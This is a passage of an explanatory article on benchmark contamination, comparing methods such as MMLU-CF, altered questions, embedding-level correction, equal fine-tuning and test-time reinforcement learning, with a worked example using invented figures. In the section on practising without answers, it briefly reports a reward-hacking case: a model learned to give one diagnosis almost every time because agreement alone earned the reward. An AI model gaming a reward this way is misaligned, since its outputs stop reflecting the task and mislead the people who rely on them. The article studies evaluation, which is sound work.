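| Reworded, shuffled and with some options replaced | 79.8 | 73.4 | 59.1 | 57.1 |

More than half of GPT-4o's 14.6-point gap between MMLU and MMLU-CF existed before the team changed any of the questions. Contamination may explain some of that, but the team also deliberately chose harder questions. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4, while the sampling for MMLU-CF centred on 6. Replacing options also makes questions harder, because the model can no longer just pick the most plausible answer.

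Rewording and shuffling should leave the difficulty about the same, so they give a cleaner comparison. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on MMLU-CF. The extra loss on MMLU, 1.1 points, may come from familiarity with its exact wording and order. The same calculation gives 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures leave out any memory that survives rewording. Yang and colleagues trained models on paraphrased questions and found that this can be considerable.

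The new test also changed some rankings. Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B were almost level on MMLU, at 82.3% and 82.0%, but scored 63.7% and 68.9% on MMLU-CF. That 5-point difference is too large to be chance on 10,000 questions. Qwen2 may have had more exposure to MMLU's questions, or Llama 3 may be better at harder ones.

MMLU-CF has four lettered options, like MMLU, and its main results also come from prompts with five solved examples. A model trained on MMLU's auxiliary split would therefore probably gain on MMLU-CF too. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test with any open model. Models now score about the same on MMLU-CF's public and private splits, so if a future model did much better on the public one, it would probably have trained on it.

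### Altered questions

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to rewrite questions from MMLU and other benchmarks, and another to check that the meaning hadn't changed. The changes included paraphrasing, reordering the options, adding irrelevant context and adding a fifth option. Most of the six models tested scored lower on the altered questions.

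Here too, a drop in score could have causes other than contamination. Adding a fifth option lowers the expected score from guessing to 20%, down from 25%, and irrelevant context can distract a model that has never seen the question. Thirty people checked 1,800 of the altered questions and judged that 94% were equivalent to the originals and 97% still had the right answer. The remaining errors alone could lower a strong model's score by a few points.

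*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* looks for the opposite sign, a score that rises when the questions are damaged. In this 2026 study, one copy of a model, the router, passes each question to a second copy, the worker, which answers without seeing the original. In the clean condition, one router passes the question along as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, between one and nine routers each delete some useful information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

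The researchers argue that if a model has never seen a question, the noisy versions should help it no more than the full question does. But with eight noisy routers, 10 of the 12 models beat their clean scores. With nine routers, 8 models did, and the average gain was 8.6 points, counting models that didn't improve as zero. One Qwen model gained 26 points in one setting. The researchers attribute these gains to the fragments together reactivating a memory of the benchmark. They call a model's tendency to respond to such cues its contamination sensitivity.

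The evidence for that explanation is weak. The test used only 100 questions, so a single score can have a standard error of up to 5 points. Each model's nine noisy scores were compared with the same clean score, so a clean score that was low by chance could make the model seem to improve in all nine settings. If noise had no real effect, about half of the 12 models would still beat their clean scores by chance. With one to seven routers, between 4 and 8 did.

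The larger rises with eight or nine routers could also occur without any memory of the benchmark. Each rewrite gives the model another chance to work on the question, and the routers may delete different details, so the worker could receive nearly all of the information plus some useful hints. Running the same procedure on newly written questions would help to show which explanation is right, because memory of the benchmark could not cause a rise there.

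Even a perfect version of this audit would not detect a gain from practice with the format. The worker must answer with a single letter in both conditions, so a model that has learned to do this benefits equally in both.

### Correcting the score during the test

Another approach is to try to remove the effect of contamination while the model answers, without changing its weights or the text of the question. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. DeconIEP, the method in *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026), trains a small network to add a correction to these numbers, changing none of them by more than 0.001.

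The correction is meant to make the model answer more like a reference model with less exposure to the benchmark, usually the version from before fine-tuning. The main part of the training objective is to minimise

KL(answers of the tested model given e + δ ‖ answers of the reference model given e)

Here e is the embedding of the question and δ is the correction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

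To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three models on general instructions mixed with MMLU questions, and trained clean versions on general instructions alone. In one condition, which is similar to training on the auxiliary split, they tested the models on MMLU questions that were not in the training data. They call any rise in accuracy "domain-level contamination". The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly.

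| Model | Clean version | Trained on other MMLU questions | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.6 | 47.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.6 |

Training on other MMLU questions added between 7 and 12 points, a range that includes the average gain of 8.6 points from the auxiliary split. The correction brought every model to within 3 points of its clean version. It worked less well when the training data had included the test questions. In that case, Llama 3 scored 92.1% before the correction and 74.1% after it, while the clean version scored 57.6%. On a benchmark that was not involved in the contamination, the correction lowered scores by between 1 and 4 points.

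The method learns to imitate a less prepared model. If fine-tuning on medical questions had taught the model some medicine, the correction might remove that too, and the result would look like successful decontamination. A corrected score close to the clean one therefore doesn't show whether the original gain was real. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on medical textbooks without any exam questions and check that the correction preserves the gain. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a suitable reference model, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

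### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the opposite approach, equal preparation, to compare older and newer models. They fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it.

In the broadest test so far, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the version that did best on validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

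To measure how well two benchmarks agree, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The agreement score is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs of models. With the shared preparation, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and between the two mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

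This is useful evidence about wider ability, because a lead that remains after equal preparation is more likely to appear on other tests. To check whether fine-tuning creates the agreement artificially, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. None of the models could have seen this text in training. For models without instruction tuning, this ranking closely matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed.

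Some of the agreement probably reflects differences in model size. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything once they are familiar with the task. After equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models with more pretraining compute scored higher on that factor. A shared ranking of such different models is less useful for choosing between two models of the same size.

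Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, and in it the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Developers would then have less reason to prepare for the test in secret, since every model would be prepared anyway.

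### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Preparing two models equally for a benchmark requires training data, and the choice of data could easily decide which model scores higher. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

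Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question with reinforcement learning, mainly to learn the form of the task. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the right answers:

1. The model answers each question 32 times.
2. The program treats the most common answer as correct.
3. Training rewards the responses that gave this answer, which makes similar responses more likely.

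The first stage can be essential. One model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a benchmark of hospital cases, because agreement alone earned the reward.

Wang and Heckel used this method to test whether fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning had made models better at mathematics. Before the shared practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27.07 points on MATH500. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished. In a pair of small Llama models, the fine-tuned model's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75. The Llama base model first scored 0.6%, and practice without an answer key raised its score to 40.5%, so the first score understated what it could do.

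The fine-tuned models' original scores came from the papers that introduced them, which may have used different prompts and other settings, so some of the initial lead may reflect testing conditions rather than training. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on the stronger model's worked answers, kept an advantage after the shared practice. This suggests that the shared practice doesn't erase every difference between models, and that learning from a stronger model can add real ability.

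Training a model on the questions of the test it will take is open to objection even if the model never sees the right answers, because it could memorise its own majority answers. To check for this, the researchers split MATH500 into halves, trained several models on one half and tested them on both. The scores on the two halves were almost identical, so the gain doesn't depend on having practised on a particular question. However, both halves come from the same benchmark, and gains can fail to carry over to other benchmarks, as happened in the MuSR experiment.

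A second objection is harder to answer, because the practice changes what the score measures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. The right answer is then its most common one, and training can push the frequency of that answer towards 100%.

A fine-tuned model that already answered consistently has less to gain from equal preparation. Part of its original lead may have come from that consistency, which matters to anyone who asks a question only once. Equal preparation removes this advantage along with any that came from familiarity with the benchmark. It is therefore useful for comparing what models could do after practice, but a poor guide to how reliably they work as released.

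Some evidence suggests that the method finds differences that matter on more than one test. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 before practice to 0.91 afterwards. In a test with one small model, the method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. It doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where two correct answers can look completely different, so a majority vote means little.

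### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and its MMLU score rises by 9 points, from 43% to 52%. The developer wants to know whether the model has learned anything about MMLU's subjects, and runs three further tests on the original and fine-tuned versions:

- MMLU under cloze scoring, without lettered options.
- A private set of new questions in MMLU's format.
- MMLU again, after both versions have had the same practice with lettered questions.

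The invented figures below show the fine-tuned version's lead, in percentage points, under three possible explanations.

| Test | It practised the format | It memorised test questions | It learned the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Private questions, multiple choice | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| MMLU, after equal preparation | 0 | 8 | 8 |

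Practice and learning both raise the score on the private questions by 8 points, so those questions can't distinguish between them. Equal preparation can't separate memory from learning, because a model that has memorised the answers will still know them after more practice. A developer who reports only one of these tests could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. If a model still leads on the private questions after equal preparation, its lead is much harder to explain without some real learning.

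Cloze scoring is the weakest of the three tests because it can miss memorised letters and small gains in knowledge. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models' results matched the first column both under cloze scoring and after equal preparation.

Results will often be mixed. If the lead were 2 points under cloze scoring, 8 on the private questions and 3 after equal preparation, practice would most likely account for about two-thirds of the gain and learning for the rest. The private test would need to be large to support such a conclusion. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 43% is about 0.7 points, but with 1,000 it is 2.2, so a real 3-point lead could easily go undetected.

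The developer could then try a different kind of test, such as one that requires short written answers to medical or legal questions. Success would be the best evidence that the knowledge is useful outside MMLU. Failure would be harder to interpret, because training on multiple-choice questions can make a model worse at writing answers, as it did for the models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned.

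### Is answering in the required format an ability?

One reply is that a model that answers correctly in the required format has a useful skill, however it was acquired. Even *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, which is critical of benchmark scores, accepts this. Many real systems use standard prompts and restrict the form of the answer. A hospital that wants to sort messages into four categories, for example, needs a model that reliably names one of the four, and can't use one that identifies the right category but prints the wrong letter.

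An untuned score is indeed the right one for a buyer who will use the model as it is, provided that the test resembles the job. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt make the same point, and recommend equal preparation in addition to ordinary testing, mainly for people who plan to adapt a model to a new task.

But the skill takes little training to acquire, and one pass through the auxiliary split is enough for most older models. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway has little reason to prefer one that has already had this practice. If the buyer chose a model for its higher MMLU score, and that lead came entirely from practice with the format, the lead could disappear early in fine-tuning.
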